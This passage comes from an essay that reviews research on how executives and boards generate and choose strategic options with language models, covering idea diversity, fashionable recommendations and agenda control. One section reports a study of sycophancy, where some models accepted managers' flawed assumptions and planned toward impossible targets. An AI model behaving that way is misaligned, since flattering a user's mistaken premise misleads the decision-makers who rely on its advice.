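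Executives usually work in teams, but this may help less than one would expect. In one experiment on the parking problem, pairs of students who discussed it did no better than students working alone. Groups did somewhat better than individuals at guessing students' majors from the classes they took. Lists from groups of four had a 43 percent chance of containing the right major, compared with 34 percent for lists from individuals.

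The experiments left out sponsors, deadlines and bosses, so they probably understate how much an organization can narrow a list. But they also left out staff, consultants and months of preparation, which may supply much of what an executive forgets.

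## What kinds of options do language models draft?

A language model can draft more options than any executive could read, and in several tests people preferred its options to those written by other people. But the options tend to be similar, especially when many people ask the same model separately. When models have to recommend one of two strategies, they often pick the more fashionable one. Most of the evidence concerns product ideas and moral dilemmas, not strategic decisions, and much of it comes from older models.

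### More ideas, and better ones on average

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared product ideas from students and from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In 2021, 50 students on an MBA course had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 write another 200. GPT-4 received the same instructions as the students, and for its last 100 ideas it also received six successful ideas from earlier classes.

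College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average purchase probability was 40 percent for the students' ideas, 46 percent for ideas GPT-4 wrote without examples, and 49 percent for those it wrote with examples. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. Rewriting the students' ideas in a similar style barely changed their ratings, so GPT-4's writing style does not seem to explain the difference. Raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students'.

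The user decides how many options the model drafts. Terwiesch and colleagues put the cost of an idea from a company's own staff at tens to hundreds of dollars, while one more idea from a model costs almost nothing. The model therefore makes it cheap to list alternatives, but not to develop them. The machine-tool manufacturer, for example, would still have to pay for a feasibility study of each option it took seriously.

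### How similar the ideas are

To measure diversity, the researchers used embeddings, which represent each description as a long list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two descriptions is 1 if their numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if the descriptions have nothing in common. For a whole set of ideas:

diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of ideas

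For example, an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand are close together, while a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is far from both.

The students' ideas had a diversity score of 0.773. GPT-4's scored 0.585 without examples and 0.572 with them, so the examples that raised the average rating did not make the ideas more diverse. Differences in wording explain little of the gap between the students and GPT-4, since 80 to 90 percent of it remained after a model rephrased all the ideas.

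Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern in data from three earlier studies. In the study closest to strategy, people proposed business ideas that reuse materials or reduce waste. The average similarity between ideas was 0.38 for people working without GPT-4 and 0.56 to 0.68 for people working with it, depending on how they used it.

GPT-4 did not miss many popular products. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had written, the less people wanted to buy it, and the students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that scored above the median on both novelty and purchase intent. This is reassuring for a company choosing a cheap product, but less so for one making a strategic decision, because an unusual option may look unattractive until somebody has studied it, and similar options can all fail for the same reason.

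### One list or many

Embeddings can also exaggerate how similar a model's ideas are. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both come with sensors, tracking and an app. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they used different words.

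Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products by fitness goal, psychological need and product form, which allows 810 combinations. They collected ten ideas from each of 99 people and each of 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations, and GPT-4o's covered 89. The researchers estimate that the standardized gap between people and GPT-4o looks two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as it does with their categories.

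The better measure depends on the decision. A company choosing what to manufacture would treat the kettlebell and the jump rope as two options, but a company deciding whether to make connected devices at all would treat them as variants of one. The embedding score is more accurate for the second company.

The study also found that the loss of variety occurred between sessions. Within a session, GPT-4o's ideas were about as varied as one person's, with each new idea adding about one new category in both cases. But the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while the first ideas of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7, on a scale where ten identical ideas would cover three.

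An executive probably loses little variety by asking a model for ten options instead of writing the list alone. A company loses more if it used to collect suggestions from ten people and now collects them from ten sessions with the same model. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ideas were less diverse when they asked for one idea per session (0.452) than when it wrote long lists and could take its earlier ideas into account (0.679).

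Deng and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. Each person knows a small, distinctive part of what humanity knows, so different people start from different places. Training combines the writing of millions of people into one model, and developers then adjust it toward answers that human raters prefer on average. Every new session starts from the same place unless the user supplies something different.

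### Similar advice for competing firms

Separate sessions with one model also roughly approximate separate companies using it. If the machine-tool manufacturer and its rival both ask the model how to win customers, they may get the same first suggestion. A suggestion that would be good for either firm alone, such as offering cheaper machines to small workshops, could hurt both if each follows it, because they would compete for the same workshops.

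Deng and colleagues warn that such convergence could reduce the variety of products on the market, because many firms use the same few models with similar prompts. They cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics science as a whole explored.

The experiments do not establish that competitors' strategies have become more alike. Real companies can give a model their own sales figures, costs and customer complaints, which would make its suggestions differ more from one company to another. A company that types in a short general question is much less protected from getting options similar to its competitors'.

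### Ways to widen the range

Terwiesch and colleagues tested other models and several ways of prompting them. Except where noted in the table, each model received only the students' instructions.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models mixed | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, answering as 20 random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
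| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, revising short drafts to differ before expanding them | 0.698 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, making existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The mixed set contained equal numbers of ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its diversity was statistically indistinguishable from that of the students' ideas. But GPT-4 Turbo alone scored within 0.007 of the mixed set on diversity, so most of the improvement over GPT-4 came from using better models. Mixing is more useful because it protects against relying on a model with a narrow range, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which repeatedly proposed desk organizers. A company rarely knows in advance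 which models have this problem.

Generating more ideas helped GPT-4o match the students' ideas, but slowly. As the GPT-4o set grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, or about 12 percent. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711. The average was still falling at 1,000 ideas, but no board will read that many, so someone has to shorten the list.

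GPT-4o rewrote each idea twice to make it bolder, but many of the results converged on the same features, particularly scents.

Personas worked better in the fitness study, where Deng and colleagues told each session to answer as a different person, drawn at random from a large public collection. The personas included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist. Together, these sessions covered 208 combinations, as many as the human participants did. Sessions that answered as well-known fitness entrepreneurs covered 164, probably because the entrepreneurs have more in common.

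The random personas had a drawback in that each session stayed closer to its starting point. To counter this, the researchers had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then expand them into full ideas. With 83 sessions or people in each group, the model, using both personas and revision, produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from people working normally. People who followed the same steps did not produce a wider range.

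These results concern only the range of options, and Deng and colleagues leave open how range relates to novelty, feasibility and usefulness. An ink chemist's view of the machine-tool business, for example, would make the list more varied but might not add any option the manufacturer could carry out.

### Are newer models more varied?

Terwiesch and colleagues found that most models released after the original GPT-4 had a wider range, although the improvement was uneven and o3-mini was worse. Deng and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated their study with two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

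| Source | Combinations with ordinary instructions | Combinations with personas and revision |
|---|---|---|
| 99 people | 208 | not applicable |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 264 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 | 263 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 274 |

The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered only 4.2 categories on average, close to the minimum of three. Deng and colleagues suggest that developers' growing emphasis on reliability and following instructions may push models toward the same starting points. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning effort setting, so it might cover more categories at a higher one.

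The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Terwiesch and colleagues had each model write 100 ideas at a time, while Deng and colleagues compared separate sessions of ten ideas each. Still, a company cannot assume that a newer model will produce a wider range of ideas by default. The newer models responded as well as GPT-4o did to personas and revision, which suggests they could produce varied ideas but did not do so unprompted.

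### Fashionable recommendations

In March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina examined whether models' advice fits a particular company, which product ideas for students or gym members do not test. They asked models to choose between opposed strategies. According to *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), they ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In one scenario, a firm had to choose between using technology to replace workers and using it to help them do their jobs. In another, it had to put either long-term or short-term growth first.

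The models usually chose the same side across cases, such as helping workers rather than replacing them, which suggests they were not responding to the details of each case. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, describes the models as choosing the same trendy strategies almost uniformly, "regardless of context". The researchers think models absorb the positive or negative associations that words such as "augmentation" and "commoditization" have in their training text.

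A uniform answer may still be right. Long-term growth may be the better goal for most companies, and human consultants might favor it just as often. A stronger test would measure how often models choose an unfashionable strategy when experts agree it is the right one.

The study also tested which of two given options a model preferred, not how wide a range of options it would list. A model that nearly always recommends helping workers could still include automation if a manager asked for five options. Rogelberg reports that the researchers themselves consider models useful for generating alternatives and finding blind spots.

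ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one. That can be sensible, since a firm can automate one department and not another. It can also resemble the blending that Alexander described, in which an option becomes more acceptable by losing what made it different.

AI itself is another fashion that models may favor. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to recommend options in several domains repeatedly put AI-related ones first, and treats this as a possible bias toward the field that produced the models. The machine-tool manufacturer may well need an AI project, but a model's ranking one first is weak evidence of that.

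### Unclear questions and mistaken managers

How well the options suit the case also depends on what the manager tells the model. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 30 deliberately ambiguous management scenarios. One task asked for a "highly effective" plan to review "all new and under-performing channels". The task did not define "effective", and "new and under-performing" could mean only channels that were both, or all channels that were either.

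The models looked for such ambiguities and wrote questions about them, a person answered, and the models then made a decision. Clearing up the ambiguities improved the advice on strategic, tactical and routine decisions. The largest gain was in how well the advice respected the constraints of the case. An option that breaks a constraint, such as a limit on borrowing, makes the list longer, but the board can't choose it.

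The researchers also gave the models instructions based on flawed assumptions, to test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is wrong. A sycophantic model given a mathematically impossible sales target will write a plan to reach it. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

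Ozturk Birim and colleagues found that some of the four models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. Whether a manager's mistake gets challenged therefore depends on the model, and a newer version from the same company may behave differently.

Sycophancy can narrow the range of options on a list without shortening the list. Suppose the chief executive of the machine-tool manufacturer tells a model that the firm is losing customers because it is too small, when it is actually losing them because its machines break down. A compliant model might suggest five companies to buy and three to merge with, but none of these options would make the machines more reliable. The Oklahoma students made a similar mistake when they kept returning to the causes in their first story, although they had come up with that story themselves.

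### When a model also picks the shortlist

A company that asks for hundreds of ideas may well use a model to reduce them to five. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, provide evidence that models and people may choose differently. They collected 307 moral dilemmas, each with two options, and added two alternatives to each. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the problem, for example by bringing in someone whose interests the original options had ignored. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants and 15 models then chose among the four options.

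| Who chose | Chose an added alternative when people wrote it | Chose an added alternative when GPT-5 wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| All 15 models | 41% | 82% |

The models chose GPT-5's alternatives twice as often as the human-written ones, while people chose both about equally often. Choi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause, because GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas. Alternatives may have been easier to find in GPT-5's dilemmas. But if that fully explained the difference, people should also have chosen GPT-5's alternatives more often.

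GPT-5's preference for its own writing cannot explain most of the gap. The difference was 45 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 41 for the other models, which came from several companies. The models may all favor a certain kind of answer. If so, using another company's model to screen the options would not solve the problem.

The kinds of options the models drafted may also have been the right ones. In a separate comparison on the same dilemmas, evaluators generally preferred alternatives from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 to those that graduate students and graduates wrote. GPT-5's compromises won 58 percent of their comparisons, and the human-written ones won 29 percent. The advantage was smaller for feasibility, and evaluators rated GPT-5's alternatives that changed the terms of the problem barely more feasible than the human ones, at 44 and 43 percent.

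If there is a bias, it matters most when the same system drafts and screens options, because that system will undervalue the options it did not write. Suppose a company has one option from its staff and one from a model, equally good on average and independent of each other. If the judge always picks the better one, the company gains an average of 0.56 standard deviations over having a single option, as before. If the judge overrates the model's option by one standard deviation, the judge will pick that option 76 percent of the time and the gain falls to 0.44. If the judge overrates it by two, those figures become 92 percent and 0.21.

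## What do executives do with options drafted by AI?

No study seems to have counted how many alternatives executives weigh with and without AI, so nobody knows whether AI drafting has raised the number. Surveys from 2026 suggest that directors use AI mostly to read and prepare for meetings. In the closest experiment to such a count, student teams that could use a language model early had five times as many ideas to choose from as teams without one. But they wrote down fewer ideas of their own and submitted, on average, less than one proposal more than the other teams.

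### Reading, testing, proposing and recommending

Suppose the directors of the machine-tool manufacturer receive the proposal to buy its rival. If they ask a language model to summarize the board paper, they get no new options. If they ask for arguments against the purchase, they may reject it but will have no alternative. They get more alternatives only if they ask how else the firm could win back its customers. If they then ask which alternative is best, they get a recommendation and may stop considering the rest.

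Surveys mostly record the use of AI for reading and preparation. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82 percent of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months. About 45 percent had used it to prepare for discussions or to compare the company with its peers and market, and about 30 percent to summarize board papers. The magazine ran the survey with the Diligent Institute, whose parent company sells software to boards.

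OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, surveyed 531 governance professionals and reports that 92 percent of directors use AI. According to Fortune's *Most boards have no AI policy. Directors use it anyway*, an article sponsored by OnBoard, 54 percent of the directors who use AI summarize board papers with it. Both companies benefit if directors believe their peers already use AI, and both may more easily reach people who like software, so the true figures are probably lower.

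Corporate secretaries, who organize board meetings, often don't know what directors do with AI. The consulting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, surveyed mainly secretaries and in-house lawyers at 92 public and 14 private companies for *Board use of AI* (2026). Respondents reported whether, to their knowledge, the board had used AI for various activities in the past six months. At the public companies, 71 percent of those who answered did not know whether directors had used it for meetings. Only 7 percent, or about four of 61, said the board had used it for strategy, which included reviewing, developing and modeling it. The answer choices did not include drafting alternatives.

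Some respondents told Deloitte that the AI use they reported may have been by managers or staff preparing material for the board. If so, researchers who survey directors are asking the wrong people, because managers and staff usually write the list of options.

Headlines can also make boards' use of AI sound more advanced than it is. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) presents a survey of 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards. Of those surveyed, 84 percent said their boards had discussed which decisions people should lead and which AI should lead. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reaches 98 percent by also counting boards that had discussed AI but left any action to management, and describes 49 percent as being at "the implementation stage". *Bots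 in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes what is apparently the same 49 percent as reviewing which decisions people should continue to make, which a board can do without having used AI for any decision.

Birchall also describes a chief executive and a director using AI to test proposals. The chief executive has it play an activist investor, and the director, whose company makes many acquisitions, asks it to argue against every deal. These examples seem to come from the head of Diligent, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. Such tests could prevent bad purchases, but the board would still face a whether-or-not decision.

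The most specific figures on who proposes options come from project work rather than boardroom decisions. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants in AI-assisted projects who had proposed each option and who had selected it. In 55 percent of decisions about methods, AI proposed the method and a person selected it. People made the final choice in 86 percent of decisions about methods and 93 percent of those about goals or scope. Participants may have been reluctant to admit that AI had chosen for them. The figures also don't distinguish decisions in which AI proposed one method from those in which it proposed ten.

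For recommendations, the evidence comes mainly from vendors. Dataiku, which sells AI software, reports that 34 percent of the chief executives in its 2026 survey use an arrangement in which AI recommends and people approve. That resembles completed staff work, but the figure may include routine decisions such as how much stock to order. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that in a survey commissioned by the software company SAS, nearly 90 percent of 2,700 decision-makers said AI agents play some decision-making role in their organizations. That role could be of almost any kind or size.

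A few organizations have gone further. In 2025, for example, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a seat and a vote on its board. Birchall reports that, according to the fund's chief executive, the system voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but the system remains on the board as a pilot.

Executives may also be more willing than their staff to accept what AI recommends. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes an August survey of 5,002 US office workers who use AI, run by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Thirty-three percent of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 35 percent of managers and 16 percent of workers who manage nobody. The survey left out executives who don't use AI and presumably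 trust it less. Peck notes that it also didn't measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions.

### More ideas, but fewer of their own

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted options at more than one stage in *Too Late to Prune*. They asked 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university to design products combining two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. Teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to review their work. The researchers randomly assigned when each team could use the language model DeepSeek V3.2. Four experts then rated the proposals without knowing which teams had used it.

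| When teams could use AI | Ideas written down by the end of the search | Proposals submitted | Creativity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| While searching | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| While selecting | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |

After 15 minutes, people with early access to AI had five times as many ideas as those without it. But they submitted an average of 2.9 proposals instead of 2.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

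Teams that had AI while searching wrote down 1.3 ideas of their own, while teams without it wrote down 3.9. This probably overstates the drop, because the researchers counted an idea as AI-derived if it matched something the model had written, even if a student had also thought of it. Students who already had a long list may also have seen no need to write down ideas that came up in conversation.

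The 19.8 ideas were probably not all distinct alternatives either. About a third of them reappeared in the submissions, which would put roughly six ideas in fewer than three proposals. Teams may have merged several ideas into one product, or the count may include variants and individual features.

Early access still improved the proposals, which experts rated about half a point higher than those of teams without AI. Huang and colleagues calculate that choosing the best two of 20 ideas instead of the best two of four would add 0.46 points, close to the actual difference. But the calculation assumes perfect judgment and AI ideas exactly as good as the students' own, so it does not establish that having more ideas to choose from caused the whole improvement.

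Teams that received AI only while selecting used 29 percent of their requests to ask for new options, compared with 11 percent for teams that had used AI from the start. They did this even though they had already searched for options and both they and the model had been instructed to refine the existing ones. Only 11 percent of the ideas they had written down earlier reappeared in their submissions, compared with 32 percent for teams without AI. They submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, but the average rating was not detectably higher.

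Some of those late proposals had received little scrutiny. The model answered only the student who asked, and nearly 10 percent of the ideas it supplied during selection went into the submission without ever appearing in the team's chat, compared with about 4 percent of those it supplied during the search. A chief executive who asks a model for three alternatives the night before a board meeting could similarly add options that nobody has weighed.

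The students knew that the number of proposals they submitted counted slightly toward a cash prize, an incentive that executives usually lack. Executives often have to present a single recommendation, so AI might lengthen their final lists even less. But a company has months rather than 40 minutes, so it can study late additions properly.

### Does reading the draft first narrow people's thinking?

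De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that a model's suggestions can come to mind so easily that they block ideas a person would otherwise have recalled. This might lead people to add fewer ideas to an AI-written list. The problem could be worse if the model starts with typical ideas, because readers would then struggle to move beyond them.

They might also add fewer ideas to save effort, because they think the list is long enough. In that case they could produce more if asked, whereas people whose memory is blocked would find it hard even when they tried. The 1.3 ideas in the experiment by Huang and colleagues fit either explanation.

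Earlier experiments had mixed results. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who received AI-generated images during a design task produced fewer and less varied ideas, which tended to stay close to the images. It also describes a 2025 study in which generative AI improved creative performance, apparently because it helped people move away from their existing ideas. Someone drafting options with only one idea in mind may benefit from reading any list, but someone with several ideas may lose some by reading the list first.

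Whether people think for themselves before consulting AI seems to matter. Huang and colleagues cite another 2025 study, in which writers converged on a language model's suggestions if they consulted it first, but not if they consulted it after thinking for themselves. Some people already seem to prefer to think first. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), a participant said nobody in the team wanted to use AI "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Other participants worried it would influence them.

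Suggestions can also affect people who don't copy them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing essays with an AI autocomplete tool. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly. If option lists work the same way, counting the sentences an executive copied from a model would understate the model's influence.

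### Choosing from an AI-written list

No one seems to have counted how often executives choose the first or recommended option on an AI-written list. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) notes that even in design, researchers have paid less attention to how the presentation of several AI outputs affects which one people select. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that made recommendations with one that built on the user's own reasoning. One participant described looking at the recommendations first. This is only one person's account, but the habit would be easy to measure.

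The best evidence on what happens to real businesses comes from an experiment with an older model. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an assistant based on GPT-4 in 2023, and gave the other 318 links to standard business guides. The researchers instructed the assistant to answer each question with three to five numbered strategies. An entrepreneur could type a number to get three to five more tips on that strategy.

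A milk seller asked an AI assistant how to keep customers after raising prices. The assistant suggested explaining the increase, adding small extras, emphasizing quality, talking more with customers, and offering flexible prices. The seller typed "5" to choose flexible prices and received another list, which included smaller quantities, bulk discounts, a loyalty program, and payment plans. These were mostly different ways to carry out flexible pricing, so counting every numbered item would exaggerate how many alternatives the seller had.

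Otis and colleagues found that an AI assistant had no detectable average effect on entrepreneurs' revenue and profit. Those whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better, though the gain is less certain than the loss. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference to which suggestions they acted on. The researchers explain in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that the weaker performers more often chose generic advice, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising.

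Lack of money may be a reason too, alongside poor judgment. A struggling shopkeeper with excellent judgment might still choose a price cut because they can't afford a new product line.

An entrepreneur who felt obliged to pick one of the assistant's suggestions could end up worse off than one who had received none. The assistant was instructed to suggest strategies to implement, so "change nothing" was probably seldom on the list. A longer list should not hurt someone who can always reject it and carry on as before.

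The trial did not establish how many alternatives the entrepreneurs considered. The researchers asked them to describe changes they had made to their businesses, and those with the assistant wrote about as much as those without it. Among weaker performers, the median was 33 words with the assistant and about 36 without it. Among stronger performers, it was 39 with the assistant and 42 without it. Word counts are a crude measure, but there is no sign in them that the assistant's steady suggestions led to many more changes. Newer models may give better advice, but entrepreneurs would still have to choose among the suggestions.

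An experiment with executives tested forecasts rather than options. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the others discussed the question with peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and they made worse forecasts than those who had talked to peers.

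This result is a reason not to let one AI conversation replace a discussion with colleagues, but it's weak evidence that AI makes executives worse forecasters in general. Everyone forecast the price of the same stock, Nvidia, so one price movement determined which forecasts looked good. If the stock had risen sharply that month, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without help.

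### A count that would settle it

AI has probably increased the number of options that some drafters see, because asking for ten takes seconds. There is much less reason to think it has increased the number that executives compare. Suppose the manufacturer's finance director asks a model for twelve ways to win back customers, discusses three with colleagues, and has one studied in detail. If the board receives only that one, it has no more options to compare than if the director had started with one.

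A useful study would follow the same decisions through all of these stages. Before anyone consulted a model, each person involved would list the options they could think of. Researchers would then record the model's list, the options somebody evaluated, the list the board received, and who or what first suggested the chosen option. Raters who did not know whether the drafter had used AI would group variants of the same idea and count the status quo separately. The pilot study *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026) similarly counts the distinct types of perspective people consider in ethical decisions under different conditions of AI use.

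Keeping a comparison group away from AI would be difficult, since a manager can consult a model on a phone. Companies could randomly select half of their strategic decisions, require the drafter to ask a model for alternatives in those, and record any AI use in the other half. This would measure the effect of the requirement rather than the effect of AI itself. Drafters in both groups would have to write down their own options first, because doing so might make them think of more.

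The study would need several companies. Nutt's larger collection suggests that at most about 20 percent of decisions normally have more than one developed alternative. If the rate is 20 percent, researchers would need about 160 decisions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent, and nearly 600 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent. They would need more if decisions within a company resemble one another.

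## How much power does a short list give to its drafter?

A drafter can greatly influence a decision without formal authority, because nobody can choose an option they have never heard of. How much influence the drafter has depends on what the decision-makers could do without the list. A biased list does little harm to a board that has a good fallback and ideas of its own, but a board with neither may accept almost anything. Executives gave this power to staff and consultants long before language models existed, so AI is more likely to shift existing power than to create new power.

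### The best of what is available

Decision-makers who judge options correctly will choose the best of the fallback (usually the status quo), the options on the list, and any options they add themselves. The drafter controls only the list, but in many decisions most of the options come from it.

Suppose the machine-tool manufacturer's acquisitions department drafts the options for winning back customers. Its staff would manage any purchase, so they gain from large deals. They know all five options below. The board knows only the status quo and whatever the department lists, but it correctly values every option it sees.

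| Option | Value to the company ($ million) | Value to the department (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Make the machines more reliable | 10 | 2 |
| B. Develop a new product | 8 | 5 |
| C. Form a joint venture with the rival | 7 | 7 |
| D. Buy the rival | 5 | 9 |
| E. Buy a larger foreign competitor | 3 | 10 |
| Status quo | 4 | 0 |

If the board asks for one proposal, the department would like to list E, but the board would reject E because doing nothing is worth more. The department therefore lists D, and the board accepts it. The company gains $5 million instead of the $10 million it could have had, even though every figure in the board paper may be accurate.

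If the board asks for two proposals, the department lists D and E. The directors now have a real comparison to make, but they clearly prefer D, so the company still gets $5 million. Adding proposals to buy the rival with shares or in two stages would make the list longer without changing the result.

A board that insisted on distinct options would do better once it asked for at least three. The third would have to be A, B or C, and the department would choose C, raising the company's gain to $7 million. A fourth option would raise it to $8 million and a fifth to $10 million. But this works only because the department has just two poor options, D and E. Real companies have many, and a determined drafter could fill a list of ten with them.

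Suppose the department lists D and somebody else adds one option, drawn at random from the other four. If it is A, B or C, the board chooses it and gets $10 million, $8 million or $7 million. If it is E, the board keeps D and gets $5 million. The board gets $7.5 million on average, and the department's expected value falls from 9 to 5.75, though no other list would serve the department better.

One option from outside the department is therefore worth more to the company than a second and third chosen by the department. The options' independence, from the drafter as well as from each other, matters more than the length of the list. The best-of-n calculation treated options as random draws, but a drafter with a stake in the decision can keep them from being random.

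The drafter's power also depends on the value of the status quo, and is greatest when the company is in trouble. If the status quo were worth only $2 million, the department could list E and the board would accept it for a gain of $3 million. If the status quo were worth $6 million, the department would have to offer C.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, analyzed a similar situation in local government, where one body proposes a budget and residents approve or defeat it in a referendum. To isolate the effect of controlling the proposal, they left out uncertainty about what voters want. The acquisitions department's power likewise doesn't depend on deceiving anyone about what D is worth.

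A director who knows the customers well might suggest B unprompted, and the company would get at least $8 million whatever the department listed. A short list also does no harm if the drafter wants what the board wants. A department that cared only about the company would list A alone, which is the result the doctrine of completed staff work is meant to produce.

### Controlling what a group votes on

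In the 1970s, Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested this kind of power in a large flying club they belonged to, which was choosing the size and composition of its fleet. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the rest and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. In 1977 they reported that the club had chosen the kind of fleet their agenda was meant to produce.

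One meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran experiments with committees. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not know how wide that range was or exactly what the influence depended on.

A chair can sometimes decide the outcome by choosing the order of votes. For example, three directors might have to choose between buying a rival, launching a new product and cutting prices. The first director ranks the options in that order. The second prefers the product, then the price cut, then the purchase. The third prefers the price cut, then the purchase, then the product. By two votes to one, the board therefore prefers the purchase to the product, the product to the price cut, and the price cut to the purchase. If the chair first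 puts the purchase against the product, the purchase wins but then loses to the price cut. If the chair starts with the product and the price cut, the product wins but then loses to the purchase. Whichever option the chair holds back until the last vote will win, provided the directors vote for what they prefer each time.

The flying club's members could see the options, so Plott and Levine's power came from arranging the questions. Leaving an option out should be at least as effective, since members can't vote for it at any stage. But Plott and Levine's result applies best to groups that disagree and vote. A drafter can't exploit the voting order when a chief executive decides alone, and most boards discuss a proposal until they agree.

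The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in the early 1960s that researchers who looked only at open decisions missed the power to keep a question from coming up at all by confining decisions to "safe" issues. Alexander applies this idea to option lists and suggests that restricting the alternatives may be a common and effective way to prevent a decision.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions fails to separate covert control from a general bias that nobody directs. The Vietnam case shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. In November 1961 the Pentagon analyzed four options, all of them versions of escalation. President Kennedy's administration avoided the troop commitment that the Pentagon recommended, but it still escalated by increasing aid and sending more military advisers than the Geneva Accords allowed. Alexander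 thinks the military's interests and domestic politics helped exclude the alternatives, but so did a sincere and widely shared belief that other countries would fall to communism if South Vietnam did.

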